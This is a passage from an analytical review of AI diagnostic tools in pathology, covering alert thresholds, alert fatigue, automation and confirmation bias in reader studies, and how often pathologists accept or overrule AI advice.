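As the alert threshold is lowered, each additional cancer found requires more alerts and more review time. Going from the high threshold to the middle one finds 0.7 more cancers and adds 70 alerts, which works out to 100 alerts and about eight hours of review per additional cancer. Going from the middle threshold to the low one takes about 500 alerts and 41 hours per additional cancer.

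Real alerts may do worse than this, because the cancers that pathologists miss are probably harder than average for the software too. In one study, Galen flagged 38 of 39 slides (97.4%) that pathologists had signed out as cancer. In another, its estimated sensitivity was 81.0% on slides that pathologists had wrongly called benign. Part of the gap could be due to ASAP, which counted as positive in the second study but did not occur in the first.

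Galen flagged 202 of the 347 cases called benign, and experts confirmed cancer or ASAP on the flagged slides in 46 of them, so about 23% of its alerts were correct. That rate depends on how common missed lesions were in the study, which Innolitics puts at 16.4% of cases. If only 1% of cases had a missed lesion, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 534 alerts per 1,000 cases, of which about eight would be correct.

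*FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic* (Clarke, 2025), which uses the tool's new name, Ibex Prostate Detect, reports a positive predictive value of 99.6% for the heat map. That figure applies to the hottest colour on the map, where nearly all the marked area was cancer. On an average cancer slide, the hottest colour covered only 25% of the cancerous area. The full heat map covered 98.7%, but on average only 31.4% of the coloured area was cancer. These percentages measure area on the slide, not the share of alerts that were right. Clarke also writes that pathologists without AI missed 13% of the cancers that the AI identified. This appears to be 46 out of 347, the share of benign-called cases with a confirmed flag.

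As with Paige Prostate, the result from Ibex's software can also change from one scan of a slide to the next. When Ibex scanned 38 benign slides three times on one scanner, the software flagged two of them on the first and third scans but not on the second. If an alert disappears when a laboratory rescans a slide, the laboratory should not take this as evidence that the tissue is benign.

### Alert fatigue

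People who receive many false warnings may start to dismiss them without much thought, which is called alert fatigue. In hospitals, it is best known from prescribing software. There seems to be little direct research on it among pathologists, but Galen's reader study shows how often an alert system fails to correct a missed diagnosis.

Without the tool, the 12 pathologists missed cancer or ASAP in 113 reads. With it, they corrected 41 (36%). In some of the other 72 reads, the tool did not flag the slide, and in others the pathologist rejected a correct alert. If the tool flagged slides at the 81% rate from the other study, it gave correct alerts in about 92 of the 113 reads, and the pathologists rejected more than half of them.

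The pathologists also differed greatly from one another. One corrected eight of nine misses, while two corrected none. The two who corrected the largest share of their misses together made 18 of the 41 corrections, but also 19 of the 36 new false positive diagnoses. They may simply have been more willing to believe the software.

This is not evidence of fatigue as such, because about half of the slides in the study contained cancer or ASAP, and the pathologists therefore saw far fewer false alerts for each correct one than they would in ordinary work. They also had to decide from the H&E slide alone, although they could note that they would have ordered IHC or asked for a second opinion. In ordinary work, IHC might have persuaded some of them that the alert was right. But a pathologist who has learned that nine alerts in ten are false might not bother to order it.

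False alerts also tend to recur on the same kinds of tissue. In the Brazilian study, 14 of the 27 benign specimens that Paige Prostate flagged showed atrophy, or shrunken glands. At Maccabi, dead tissue and fat accounted for about a quarter of all alerts. Pathologists who have seen dozens of these will dismiss the next one faster, which saves time but can be dangerous. In Ibex's validation study, the software detected an invasive lobular cancer that one pathologist missed among inflammation and dead fat. Training the model on more of these look-alikes would be safer than letting pathologists get used to ignoring them.

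### Ranking disagreements by harm

Developers usually train neural networks as if every error were equally bad. Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, argue that the effect of errors on patients needs to be considered as well as their number. For example, a colon tool that misses a cancer and one that misses mild inflammation have each made one false negative, but only the first is likely to do serious harm. Evans and Snead propose two ways to rank errors: by the severity of their effect (none, mild, moderate or severe), and by what happens to the patient's care (no change, a delayed diagnosis, missed or delayed investigations, or missed or delayed treatment).

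*Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to IGUANA, a tool designed to report normal colon biopsies automatically. The paper focuses on false negatives because they are the errors most likely to cause harm.

A laboratory could choose its alerts using the same ranking that Evans and Snead applied to reporting a tool's errors. Let p be the probability that the AI is right about a disagreement, H the harm that a corrected diagnosis would avoid, and c the burden of a review. An alert is worthwhile if p × H is greater than c, which means that p must be greater than c/H. If a laboratory considers the harm of a missed invasive cancer to be 200 times the burden of a review, it should alert whenever p is above 0.5%. For a grade difference whose harm is only five times that burden, p would have to be above 20%.

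By that standard, the middle threshold in the table above is better than the high one, because one in 100 of the extra alerts is right. The low threshold is worse than the middle one, because only one in 500 of its extra alerts is right. If pathologists reject half of all correct alerts, the required probability doubles to 1%, and the middle threshold is no better than the high one. The calculation also requires a probability, and a neural network's score can't be treated as a probability until someone has checked it against outcomes.

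Many missed lesions would not affect treatment. Evans and Snead cite a review that found 87 missed lesions in prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients. Only 15 would definitely have changed the patient's care, and another 17 might have. A small missed focus matters less if another core from the same patient already shows cancer, though it could still matter if it has a higher grade or lies on the other side of the prostate. Galen alerts only on cases reported as fully benign, which avoids most of the trivial alerts but misses those exceptions. ASAP is harder to rank because urologists may not act on it directly, but a pathologist who notices it can order more sections and find a cancer.

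There is no agreed cut-off for a serious disagreement. Evans and Snead cite a College of American Pathologists review that found 81 different definitions of a major or significant discrepancy across 116 studies of diagnostic error.

The Maccabi alerts for invasive cancer clearly deserve a pathologist's attention, but the case for the in situ alerts is weaker. ADH can call for closer surveillance or preventive treatment, so missing it does some harm, but pathologists often disagree about where it begins. Sandbank and colleagues cite a study in which agreement on the least consistent breast diagnoses was as low as 48%. In their own validation, six cases on the border between benign tissue and DCIS or ADH had no majority diagnosis even after a third reading, and the pathologists had to settle them together at a shared microscope. Many in situ alerts will therefore lead to disagreements with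 no clear right answer.

A false cancer diagnosis can lead to needless surgery, so it ranks high on either of Evans and Snead's scales, but neither Ibex rule covers it. Alerts for false cancer diagnoses might even be right more often than the existing alerts. Suppose pathologists diagnose cancer in 1,000 cases and ten of the diagnoses are wrong. The AI from the earlier example, with 90% specificity, would classify nine of those ten as benign. With 97% sensitivity, it would also miss about 30 of the 990 real cancers. Of the resulting 39 alerts, 23% would be right, compared with 9% of alerts for missed cancers. The AI may also misclassify tissue that misled a pathologist, but even if it recognised only five of the ten benign cases, about one alert in seven would be right.

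## When pathologists accept wrong AI advice

Wrong AI advice can lead a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. To measure this bias, researchers need the pathologist's diagnosis without AI, the AI's output, the pathologist's final diagnosis and a reference diagnosis. The table shows 1,000 invented cases.

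| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist first right | 850 cases | 50 cases; the pathologist switches to the wrong answer in 15 |
| Pathologist first wrong | 80 cases; the pathologist switches to the right answer in 40 | 20 cases |

The pathologist accepts wrong advice in 15 cases, which is 1.5% of all cases but 30% of the 50 in which the pathologist is right at first and the AI is wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of those 50 in which the pathologist keeps the correct diagnosis (35, or 70%). In another 80 cases, the pathologist is wrong at first and the AI is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of those 80 in which the pathologist switches to the AI's diagnosis (40, or 50%). Researchers need both measures, because a pathologist who always follows the AI scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

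Accuracy still rises from 90% to 92.5% because the 40 corrections outnumber the 15 new errors. In the 20 cases where the pathologist and the AI are both wrong, the AI's agreement may strengthen the pathologist's mistake, a form of confirmation bias.

If a better AI misled half as often and the pathologist behaved as before, accepted wrong advice would fall to about 0.75% of all cases but stay at 30% of the cases in which the AI could mislead. A careless pathologist can therefore have a low overall rate if the AI is good.

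When the output is a number, such as the percentage of tumour cells, people can also move part of the way towards it. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means that they fully adopted its estimate. A final estimate of 10% would give a weight of −0.5, because the pathologist moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the first estimate.

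### The tumour-cell experiment

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if there are too few tumour cells. The 28 participants (25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician) made estimates for 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with AI. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown on half of the images. The AI's advice, including its errors, came from a real model. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the others.

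The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference, since direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant had switched sides to match the AI. The switch was right in 29 of these and wrong in 38. The study's main rate of automation bias, about 7%, is the 38 wrong switches as a share of all 560 estimates.

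Average accuracy still improved with AI. Estimates missed the reference by an average of about 14.4 percentage points without AI and about 12.0 with it. Some of that gain could come from practice, because everyone did the unaided round first.

Accuracy could improve even though wrong switches outnumbered right ones because the two results measure different things. If the true figure is 60% and an estimate moves from 80% to 65%, the average error falls a lot, but the sample stays above the 25% threshold. If the true figure is 27% and an estimate moves from 28% to 23%, the sample is now on the wrong side of the threshold, though the average error barely changes. A laboratory that uses the estimate only to decide whether a sample is fit for testing would care more about changes that cross the threshold. The study does not report how many participants switched sides against the AI's advice, so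 it is unclear whether threshold decisions got worse overall.

### What the 7% rate leaves out

The 560 estimates include those where the AI was right and those where the participant was wrong to begin with, and the AI could not have changed a correct answer to a wrong one in either group. The paper does not report how many estimates remain. The AI must have been on the wrong side of 25% for at least two images, because there were 38 wrong switches and each image had only 28 assisted estimates. If the AI was wrong on five images and participants were first right in 100 of those 140 estimates, they accepted wrong advice 38% of the time. If it was wrong on ten images and they were first right in 200 of 280, the rate was 19%. Someone could calculate the actual rate from the participants' data, which are public.

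The same gap affects a more reassuring claim in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report of this experiment. The paper described the participants as largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their own judgement. The 67 switches are a small share of the 560 estimates, but they might be a large share of those on which the AI and the participant disagreed. By contrast, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* cites a small study by Meyer in which pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy.

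Rosbach and colleagues also note that 7% falls within the 6–11% range that a review found in other medical fields. The match means little unless the AI systems in those studies made errors about as often as the one in theirs.

A second problem is that people's estimates vary even without AI. A participant who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 24% two weeks later. If the AI's figure is also below 25%, the study counts this as a switch towards the AI. A control group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how often this happens, but the experiment had none. Ordinary inconsistency therefore probably explains some of the 38 wrong switches and some of the 29 right ones.

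### Anchoring on the AI's number

Anchoring happens when a number that someone has already seen pulls their later judgement towards it. Rosbach and colleagues measured it with a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the participant's first and second estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the second estimate to the AI's figure. The average was 0.51.

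This variant leaves out the direction of a change, so inconsistency between a pathologist's two estimates is enough to make it positive. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI returns 40%, and the pathologist ignores it. If the second estimate is equally likely to be 15% or 25%, the ordinary weight of advice averages zero. The variant is 0.17 for 15% and 0.25 for 25%, an average of 0.21.

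Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict the assisted estimate from the participant's unaided estimate and the AI's figure. The coefficients were 0.55 for the unaided estimate and 0.44 for the AI's figure, so participants seem to have weighted the two almost equally. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the unaided estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers take the lower coefficient as a sign that participants discounted poor advice but could not disregard it.

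The regression has the same weakness. If both of a pathologist's estimates and the AI's estimate were each the true percentage plus an independent random error of similar size, the first estimate and the AI's would predict the second about equally well. The regression would then give them similar coefficients even if the pathologist never saw the AI's output. In practice, a pathologist who overestimates an image once will tend to do so again, which increases the coefficient of the first estimate. Some of the 0.44 probably reflects the AI's real influence, but the experiment can't show how much.

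Giving AI advice a weight near one half can be rational. If two independent estimates are equally accurate, their average is usually more accurate than either, and Rosbach and colleagues cite 50% as a reasonable weight for independent, well-meant advice. People typically give advice a weight of only about 30%. But anchoring on the AI's estimate does harm when the estimate is wrong and the pathologist can't tell.

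### Time pressure

Wrong switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. The countdown did seem to increase the AI's influence, as the coefficient of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and that of the participant's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This could be because people rely more on the AI when they are rushed. However, the countdown also raised the average error of unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 points, and a less reliable first estimate would have a smaller coefficient anyway.

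After wrong switches, estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude from this that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but each group had only 19 estimates, and these varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

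### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

An earlier experiment gives stronger evidence that wrong advice does harm. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues asked 11 pathologists, three of them trainees, to distinguish two kinds of liver cancer on 80 slides. Each pathologist read every slide once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Half of the readings in each session were assisted, so practice cannot explain the results.

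Average accuracy was 89.8% without AI and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But accuracy depended heavily on whether the AI was right. Compared with working without AI, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high when the AI was right and about a quarter as high when it was wrong. For a pathologist who is right 80% of the time without AI (odds of 4 to 1), correct advice would raise accuracy to about 94%, and wrong advice would lower it to about 50%.

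Ordinary inconsistency does not explain a drop of that size, because it would also have turned some wrong answers right. The pathologists' choice of patches may explain part of the drop. The AI analysed only the patches that the pathologist selected and uploaded, so an unrepresentative selection could have led both the AI and the pathologist to a wrong answer.

The harm seemed greatest on difficult tumours. On grade 3 tumours, which look least like normal tissue, pathologists were right only 31% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 76% without AI. On the easier grades, the figures were 65% and 92%. However, the unaided figures cover all tumours of those grades, and the ones the AI got wrong may have been harder for people too.

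#### Newer reader studies

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each read 658 lung cases twice, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong on 15 cases, which accounted for 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those 120 readings (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong output.

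In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became wrong. Those 12 are only 0.2% of all assisted readings. But excluding the 81 leaves at most 39 of the 120 readings in which the unaided diagnosis was correct, so pathologists gave up at least 31% of those correct diagnoses. The rate can therefore be reported as 0.2%, 31% or 77.5%, depending on which readings are counted.

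The study also gives some idea of how inconsistent pathologists are. Across all readings, 32 diagnoses were right without AI and wrong with it. In 20 of these, the pathologist had not adopted a wrong output, and in nearly all of the 20 the AI was right. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026) call changes from right to wrong between two readings "AI-induced" in *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, a study with four pathologists and 120 cases. By that definition, the lung study would have 32 AI-induced errors instead of 12. Even some of the 12 may be due to inconsistency, because the AI's mistakes were concentrated on cases that pathologists often got wrong alone.

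Recording a pathologist's opinion before and after AI advice in one sitting avoids most of this problem. In *iSight* (Leiby, Yao and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists scored images of stained tissue before seeing the AI's scores. When their score differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's score 21–34% of the time on one set of images and 18–21% on another. These rates are more informative than a share of all readings because they count only disagreements, but they don't separate correct AI advice from wrong advice.

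The most serious errors are reported in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025). Eight pathologists read 115 biopsies from the larynx, where no stain can settle whether a lesion is invasive cancer. The AI missed six of the 39 carcinomas. In the 48 assisted readings of those six slides, pathologists missed the cancer 19 times, including five times when they had found it without AI. They had also missed it without AI in the other 14, so at most 34 of the 48 unaided diagnoses were correct. The AI may therefore have led pathologists to abandon about 15% or more of their correct diagnoses on these slides.

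| Study | Right answers that became wrong | Share of all assisted readings | Share of readings in which the AI could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour-cell percentage | 38 | 6.8% | Not reported |
| Guo and colleagues, lung | 12 | 0.2% | About 31% or more |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, missed larynx carcinomas only | 5 | 0.5% | About 15% or more |

The last column is the better guide to how pathologists behave when a tool is wrong, but it is based on small numbers, and none of the three studies had a control group that read twice without AI.

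All of these rates also depend on the cases and the reference diagnosis. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), which is not about pathology, reported that over-reliance fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when 23 ambiguous images were removed from a set of 50. A reader who agrees with the AI on an ambiguous image may not have made a mistake. The same is probably true of tumour-cell estimates near 25% or adjacent Gleason grades.

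AI did more good than harm overall in both the lung and larynx studies. In the lung study, Guo and colleagues found that 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right, about 15 for every one that went from right to wrong. Of 312 carcinoma readings in the larynx study, pathologists missed about 54 without AI and 35 with it. Neither result would hold for a less accurate tool. The AI in the lung study was right in almost 98% of readings, while the one in the liver study was right in only 84% and did not clearly improve pathologists' average accuracy.

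#### Planting the errors

These pathology studies all used errors made by a real model, and such errors tend to occur in difficult cases. Researchers can separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case by choosing which suggestions will be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

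The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice because they include the help that readers got from correct suggestions. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than the lung model's. But the experiment shows that even experts can follow a wrong suggestion on a case they could otherwise have read correctly.

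### Who is most likely to follow wrong advice

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. In the tumour-cell experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or by about 0.18 between participants with less than five years and those with more than 15. However, only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience. Inexperienced readers may also be less consistent, which would raise their measured reliance even if the AI influenced them no more than anyone else.

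In the larynx study, the AI displayed a low confidence score for all six carcinomas it missed. Two less experienced pathologists still accepted predictions that were far from cancer. A specialist in head and neck pathology rejected one such prediction, low-grade dysplasia, and diagnosed high-grade dysplasia instead. This diagnosis was also wrong, but less dangerous for the patient than the AI's prediction. The specialist may have anchored on the AI's answer, moving away from it but not far enough.

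The radiology study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern with false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. However, Kiani and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience, including among specialists in digestive and liver disease.

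Rosbach and colleagues found that participants relied on the AI slightly less when they had been confident in their unaided estimate (0.03 less for each point on a five-point scale), and more when they were confident in their assisted estimate (0.08 more for each point). The second result may only mean that people feel surer of an answer that is close to the AI's. Either way, a pathologist's confidence after seeing the output is weak evidence that the pathologist has checked it.

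### False findings and missed ones

A pathologist can accept a false finding, such as benign glands that the AI marked as cancer, which researchers call a commission error. A pathologist can also miss something that the AI did not mark, which they call an omission error. These errors need different precautions, because a pathologist can re-examine a marked area but has to search the rest of the slide to find what the AI missed.

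There is much better evidence that pathologists adopt wrong AI output. In both the liver and lung studies, pathologists accepted an incorrect classification from the AI. The reader study of Ibex's Galen gives more direct evidence on false cancer findings, since its 12 pathologists made 36 new false-positive diagnoses with the tool. The missed larynx cancers are an intermediate case, because the pathologists missed a lesion but the AI had also given the whole slide an explicit wrong label.

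The evidence for omission errors comes mainly from a study by Gu, Liang and colleagues (2021) of *xPath*, a tool that grades meningioma, a brain tumour, by marking features such as dividing cells and combining them into a grade. Twelve pathologists and trainees graded 12 cases with an ordinary slide viewer and made five errors. In 20 gradings with xPath they made three errors, each a grade that was too low. Gu and colleagues traced all three to over-reliance on the AI. The participants had spent most of their effort on the areas it had marked and missed features it had not detected. One participant described getting "caught up in looking at the boxes" and forgetting to examine the whole case.

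The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three errors. Four of the five errors without AI were also grades that were too low, so participants overlooked features at least as often when there were no boxes to distract them. The sessions were also short, and some participants said they would have looked at the whole slide if they had had more time.

The risk that a pathologist overlooks a feature the AI missed probably depends on when the AI's marks appear. In a second read, the pathologist sees the marks after searching the slide. In a concurrent read, the marks are visible during the search and can determine where it begins and ends. To test whether the marks cause omissions, researchers could choose slides on which the AI marks some features and misses others, and have one group of pathologists read them with the marks and another without. If the group with the marks found fewer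 of the unmarked features, the marks would be the likely cause.

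## When pathologists overrule AI advice

A pathologist who overrules the AI may be correcting a software error or throwing away a correct finding. The override rate, which is the share of cases where the final diagnosis contradicts the AI, counts both in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented cases, the pathologist was right and the AI wrong in 50, and the AI was right and the pathologist wrong in 80. Three pathologists could handle these cases very differently and still have the same override rate:

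| Pathologist | Overrules wrong advice (of 50) | Overrules correct advice (of 80) | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 40 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| B | 50 | 25 | 7.5% | 95.5% |
| C | 5 | 70 | 7.5% | 86.5% |

The table assumes that when the pathologist and the AI are both wrong, they give the same wrong diagnosis. Pathologist C mostly rejects good advice and ends up less accurate than without AI (90%). A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If the rate falls, the software may have improved, or the pathologists may have stopped checking its advice.

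For many scores, whether a pathologist was right to overrule an AI tool depends on which experts judge the case. In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian et al. had 20 pathologists score 200 breast cancers for HER2 with and without PathAI's scoring tool. The pathologists varied widely in how often they overrode the tool, and those who scored more accurately without AI also made better overrides. However, the tool's measured accuracy depended heavily on which five experts set the reference scores, so a change of panel could turn a justified override into an error.

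### How often pathologists refuse correct advice

In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) directly measured refusals of AI advice. They asked 32 pathologists, residents and medical students to find mitoses (dividing cells) in 48 images of meningioma, first without AI and then, after a break of at least three months, with the AI's marks. The researchers set the reference answers with the help of an antibody stain for dividing cells, which makes them more reliable than answers based on opinion alone.

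On this task, participants rejected correct AI advice about 22% of the time when their unaided answer had been wrong. When their unaided answer had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up that answer about 26% of the time.

The true rate of refusal may be higher or lower. Gu and colleagues left out the three participants who had rejected the AI's advice most completely, by keeping it switched off on nearly every image. Participants also received a report on their mistakes after the first round, so they may have corrected some without the AI's help. But the screen warned them to rely on their own judgement, which could have led to more refusals.

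Pathologists seem to have rejected the AI's advice more often in Ibex's study of Galen, where they had no immunohistochemistry (IHC) to check the alerts and probably rejected more than half of the correct ones.

Other studies count how often pathologists kept their answer but not how often they were right to do so. In *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer*, three pathologists scored stains for HER2 and two hormone receptors, and the researchers asked them to look again when the AI disagreed. The pathologists kept their original score after 138 of the 304 requests (45%). In *PD-L1 expression assessment in Angiosarcoma improves with artificial intelligence support*, pathologists looked again when their score differed from the AI's by more than 10 percentage points, and they kept their score in six of 33 such readings (18%). The AI may have been right more often in this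 study, so the lower rate does not show that its pathologists were more reasonable.

In the breast study, when the AI disagreed with only one of the three pathologists, that pathologist adopted its score in 67.5% of cases. The rate was about the same when it disagreed with two, but fell to 29.4% when it disagreed with all three. If the pathologists did not know their colleagues' scores, this suggests that they were responding to something on the slide and not just defending their first answer. In ten cases, all three refused to change. The study classed these as complete failures of the AI, which is a reasonable guess, though all three pathologists could have made the same mistake.

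Pathologists do not always do better when they change their readings in response to AI. In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, three pathologists re-read 48 lymph-node images on which a group of four had not agreed. With AI, they changed 42.4% of their labels, and all three became more accurate. But *Determining HER2 Status by Artificial Intelligence* found that, in a small set of breast tumours, pathologists' agreement with the consensus score fell from a kappa of 0.85–0.88 to 0.61–0.71 after they saw the AI's results, so they would have done better to overrule it more often.

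### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. It could lead a pathologist to reject correct AI advice that conflicts with a first impression and to accept wrong advice that matches it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) looked for this bias in the tumour-cell experiment, where participants made each estimate first alone and later with AI.

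Rosbach and colleagues began with readings where the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was more than five percentage points off. The further the AI's figure was from the first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the AI's figure, with a coefficient of 0.61. A participant who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's figure would produce the same coefficient, so this result is not by itself evidence of confirmation bias. They recognised the problem and ran a second analysis.

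For this, they compared cases where the AI's figure was within 15 points of a wrong first estimate with cases where it was further away:

| | AI close to first estimate | AI far from first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Participants appeared to give the AI more weight when it supported their mistake, and they were more confident in the result. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that AI induces confirmation bias in pathology.

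The study's selection of readings weakens that conclusion. Both groups include only readings where the final estimate was still more than five points off. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a participant first estimates 70%, and the AI returns 40%. If the participant adopts the AI's figure, the final estimate is correct and the reading drops out of the analysis, but if the participant keeps 70%, the reading stays in. This removes many of the cases where participants accepted correct advice that was far from their first estimate, which makes such advice look less influential than it was. In the other group, the AI was wrong by definition, so readings where participants adopted its figure stayed in.

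Participants may also have been more confident when their answers were similar to the AI's simply because those images looked easier.

Even if the effect is real, it may be rational. The AI was badly wrong on about half of the images, so a figure far from a pathologist's estimate could be a sign that the software had failed. But correct advice is most useful when it is far from the pathologist's estimate, and a pathologist who discounts all surprising figures will lose that benefit.

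The countdown lowered the first coefficient from 0.65 to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as weaker confirmation bias under time pressure, possibly because automation bias took over. The drop could equally mean that rushed participants gave the AI's advice more weight whether or not it matched their own judgment.

They cite an experiment from elsewhere in medicine that is consistent with their conclusion. In this experiment, by Rosenbacke, doctors used AI when assessing the risk of repeated ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors changed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

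### On what grounds pathologists discount a finding

Experiments record that a pathologist rejected the AI's output but rarely why. Researchers can learn more by observing and interviewing people at work. For *Trust, Professional Vision and Diagnostic Work*, Rouncefield, Procter and Tolmie (2022) interviewed pathologists who were moving to digital slides and discussing the introduction of AI. One gave the example of diathermy, in which surgeons seal blood vessels with heat, shrivelling and darkening the nuclei at the edge of the specimen. An experienced pathologist recognises the burn from its position and ignores it, while a trainee might worry about the dark nuclei. Software that judges the nuclei without that context could make the same mistake as the trainee.

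Clinical history also matters. Another pathologist described starting each slide with questions based on the patient's history and the type of biopsy, information that an AI tool analysing only the image does not have. Ioulia Chatzistamou, writing in The Pathologist, imagines a convincing AI finding in a lymph node that turns out to have come from the wrong part of the body. The software may have recognised the pattern correctly, but its conclusion would still be wrong.

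Pathologists also learn how a tool tends to behave. The best account of this comes from breast screening. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes radiologists using a prototype that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. One radiologist, who had often seen the software mark artefacts near the edge of the film, dismissed a mark there with the words "I've seen this before". Procter and colleagues call this knowledge a "biography" of the system. They warn that it is likely to be partial and inaccurate, because radiologists build it from what they happen to see and not from knowledge of how the software works.

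Experience with a tool's past marks can justify an override or cause a bad one. If 95 of the last 100 marks at the edge of the film were artefacts, the next one probably is too, but the radiologist still has to look because it could be a real finding. A radiologist who dismisses a mark may never learn that it was right, so experience will seem to justify the dismissal.

In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), eye doctors had similar complaints about software that often marked harmless pigment in the retina as damaged blood vessels. Some cited such errors as a reason not to use it at all. Rejecting the software entirely, rather than learning to ignore one kind of false mark, also discards its correct findings.

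A pathologist who overrules a finding may have to defend the decision later. Rouncefield and colleagues note that pathologists expect one another to give professional reasons when they contest a decision. The mammography prototype's marks came without explanations, so the radiologists had to work out what each one might mean before they could explain why they were ignoring it. This effort and the fear of liability could make it easier to agree with the tool.

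### Measures meant to improve reliance

A good design would help pathologists reject wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice. Most proposed measures target only the first problem.

#### A locked first opinion

Asking pathologists to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's output is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they receive advice. It should protect correct diagnoses from wrong advice, but people may then defend whatever they have written down. Gu and colleagues warn that this could lead doctors to reject correct recommendations, citing a study of veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues (2022). Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

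This trades one error for the other, which may still be worthwhile if the tool is often wrong. A locked opinion also preserves evidence of any disagreement. Some pathologists seem to choose a similar routine. In the mitosis study, eight of the 29 people who used the AI kept it off most of the time and switched it on only briefly for each image. Gu and colleagues do not report whether those eight relied on it more appropriately.

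#### Confidence displays

Pathologists should be able to use a confidence score to decide which outputs to doubt. For this to work, the score has to be calibrated, so that outputs with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time.

Low confidence scores can be useful warnings, but in the larynx study they often failed to stop pathologists from missing the same cancers as the AI. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the slides with these missed cancers had artefacts, tissue cut at an awkward angle, or normal surface tissue above the tumour. A low score signals a need for caution but does not show where the tumour is.

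Confidence scores could also lead people to reject too many AI outputs. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, which is not specific to pathology, reports an override rate of 99.3% for outputs with 70–79% confidence, 48.1% for 80–89% and 1.7% for 90–99%. It does not establish how many of these overrides were right. If the scores were calibrated, about 110 of the 148 outputs in the lowest range were correct, and nearly all of them were overridden. The override rate drops so sharply between ranges that the pattern may partly reflect how the study defined an override.

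#### Explanations and heat maps

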